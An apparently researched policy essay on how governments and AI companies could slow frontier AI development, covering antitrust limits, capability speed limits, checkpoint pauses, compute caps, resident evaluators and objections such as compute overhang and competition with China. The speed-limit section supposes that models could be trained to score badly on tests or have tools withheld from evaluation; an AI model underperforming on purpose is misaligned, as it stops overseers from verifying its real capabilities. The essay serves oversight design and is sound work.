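A private agreement among AI companies to slow development could be illegal. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back products, and slowing AI development would delay products that customers want. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

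Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. They may have had different measures in mind. A company can admit evaluators or improve its own security without consulting anyone, but rivals can't agree on a common limit on development speed without talking to each other.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be less likely than an exemption to protect a cartel, but a company might not trust it enough to sign a binding agreement. A law that set the same limit for every developer would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than agreeing among themselves.

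### How the main instruments would work

**Speed limits** would cap how much capabilities can rise in a given period. Chan and colleagues list such a cap among the conditions governments could set, and Amodei has suggested one for recursive self-improvement as part of global talks. A cap would mainly limit acceleration from AI research automation, but it would also weaken competition by reducing what a developer could gain by rushing.

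Suppose the limit is ten points a year on a capability index, and a company finishes a model that scores 12 points higher than the one it finished six months earlier. The limit allows a 12-point gain only after more than 14 months, so the company has to wait about eight more months before using the model. The wait must apply to internal use as well as public release, because otherwise the company could use the model during those months to help build its successor.

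Evaluators could check compliance by giving every new model, released or not, tests that the company has never seen. The main danger is that a speed limit would give companies, which now want high scores, a reason to want low ones. They might train a model to do badly on the tests or leave its best tools out of the evaluation. An index made up mostly of programming and mathematics could also miss fast progress in other areas.

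**Pauses at set levels** would stop development or wider use until a company met certain safety conditions. Amodei describes a series of checkpoints that a model could pass only with certificates of alignment matched to its capabilities. Such pauses would affect both research automation and the competitive pressure to release early. A company that passed quickly would lose little time, so it would have a reason to invest in safety beforehand.

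Somebody still has to decide whether a model has reached the level, and the margin may be small, as with Anthropic's 1.97. Companies can also revise their own policies. A certificate is only as good as the tests behind it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a system much more capable than its examiners will behave well. Depending on how strict it is, a checkpoint might therefore stop development for years or let everything through.

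**Limits on compute** reduce the capability that extra investment can buy. Chips are easier to count than ideas, and inspectors can compare sales records with a site's power supply and cooling equipment, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's data centre in Horinger. But a limit on training compute alone would become less effective as software improved. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model trained at the limit two years from now could be about as good as one trained today with nine times the compute.

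Amodei also suggests limiting the internal use of AI to improve AI, which would directly slow the research loop. In the growth equation with λ = 0.5, cutting automated researchers' compute to a tenth slows progress to about a third of its former speed. Such a limit would be harder to check, because the same chips can switch between serving customers and running research agents within a day, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with data-centre operators and AI companies on ways to pause particular research workloads.

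**Outside evaluators inside companies** do not slow development by themselves, but the other three instruments depend on them. They could also ease competition, because a developer that knows its rivals are keeping to a limit has less reason to break it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and Chan and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors as a precedent.

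Anthropic's own checks missed a serious fault for eleven months. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors. Evaluators with free access might have found the gap sooner, but only if they had thought to look there.

Earlier reviews show how evaluators could fail. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. METR had far more access when it assessed Anthropic's speed, but if Anthropic made cuts, METR could only disclose that they existed and whether its findings depended on them. A rival deciding whether to slow down would need more than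 that disclosure.

Publishing everything could help other developers go faster, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for the cuts. Evaluators could avoid this by giving the details only to a regulator and publishing a verdict on whether the company had kept to its limits. The regulator would then need the power to stop a breach, since an evaluator may only be able to report it.

### Objections and replies

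**Compute that accumulates during a pause in training could produce a larger jump later.** Suppose a developer trains a new model every four months and its compute grows 2.5-fold a year. Each model then uses about 1.36 times as much compute as the last. If training stops for two years while the developer keeps adding chips, the next model can use 6.25 times as much compute as the last one, an increase equal to six normal steps. Society would have had no chance to learn from the failures of the five models in between.

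The final system is no stronger than it would have been on that date without the pause, because the developer would have had the same chips anyway. The danger comes from the size of the step, which a speed limit can reduce. If the developer may take normal-sized steps every three months instead of every four, it uses up the backlog in six years. But the rule has to hold throughout those years, and at first anyone who breaks it can gain a sixfold increase in compute at once. Limiting chip purchases during the pause would reduce the temptation to break the rule, but it would not stop researchers from saving up ideas.

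**Less careful developers could take the lead.** In *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026), Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, doubts that AI companies will stop, because of business pressure and because China might go ahead if the United States held back. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie thinks that people who believe they can control the speed are "deluding themselves". He adds that reducing investment would probably take new rules, and he is not sure they would do much good.

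The objection is strong against a long pause by one company or country. If leading Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind and Chinese progress continued at the same pace, a complete American halt would erase the lead in about 6.5 months. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers depend on copying American models. Returning to the pace of early 2025 would also erase the lead more slowly than a halt, and an agreement among American companies would at least remove the pressure they put on each other.

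Amodei proposes two kinds of agreement with China. One would have "ironclad verifiability". The other would be limited enough that neither country's cheating would pose a military threat to the other's existence. Governments could start with the second kind, for example by sharing incident reports, while funding research into better verification. Neither kind exists yet, so the objection remains serious.

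A government could also abuse the power to slow AI development. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism might let the government hold back every company except one it favoured. A published limit that applied equally to all developers, with a right of appeal, would make this harder.

**Slower progress would delay benefits.** Amodei has a personal reason to care about this, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he argues that progress would still be fast. People could also keep using existing models. Anthropic expects major changes even if capabilities stayed at their June 2026 level. By then, Mythos Preview had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and defenders were struggling to repair them quickly enough. A slower arrival of stronger models would help those defenders.

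Governments can also protect some benefits directly. Chan and colleagues suggest prizes, allocations of compute, and advance commitments to buy treatments for neglected diseases. If a limit kept some compute out of AI research, that compute could be used for such work. This would not replace every discovery that a stronger model might have produced, and the delay would harm the people who would have benefited from those discoveries.
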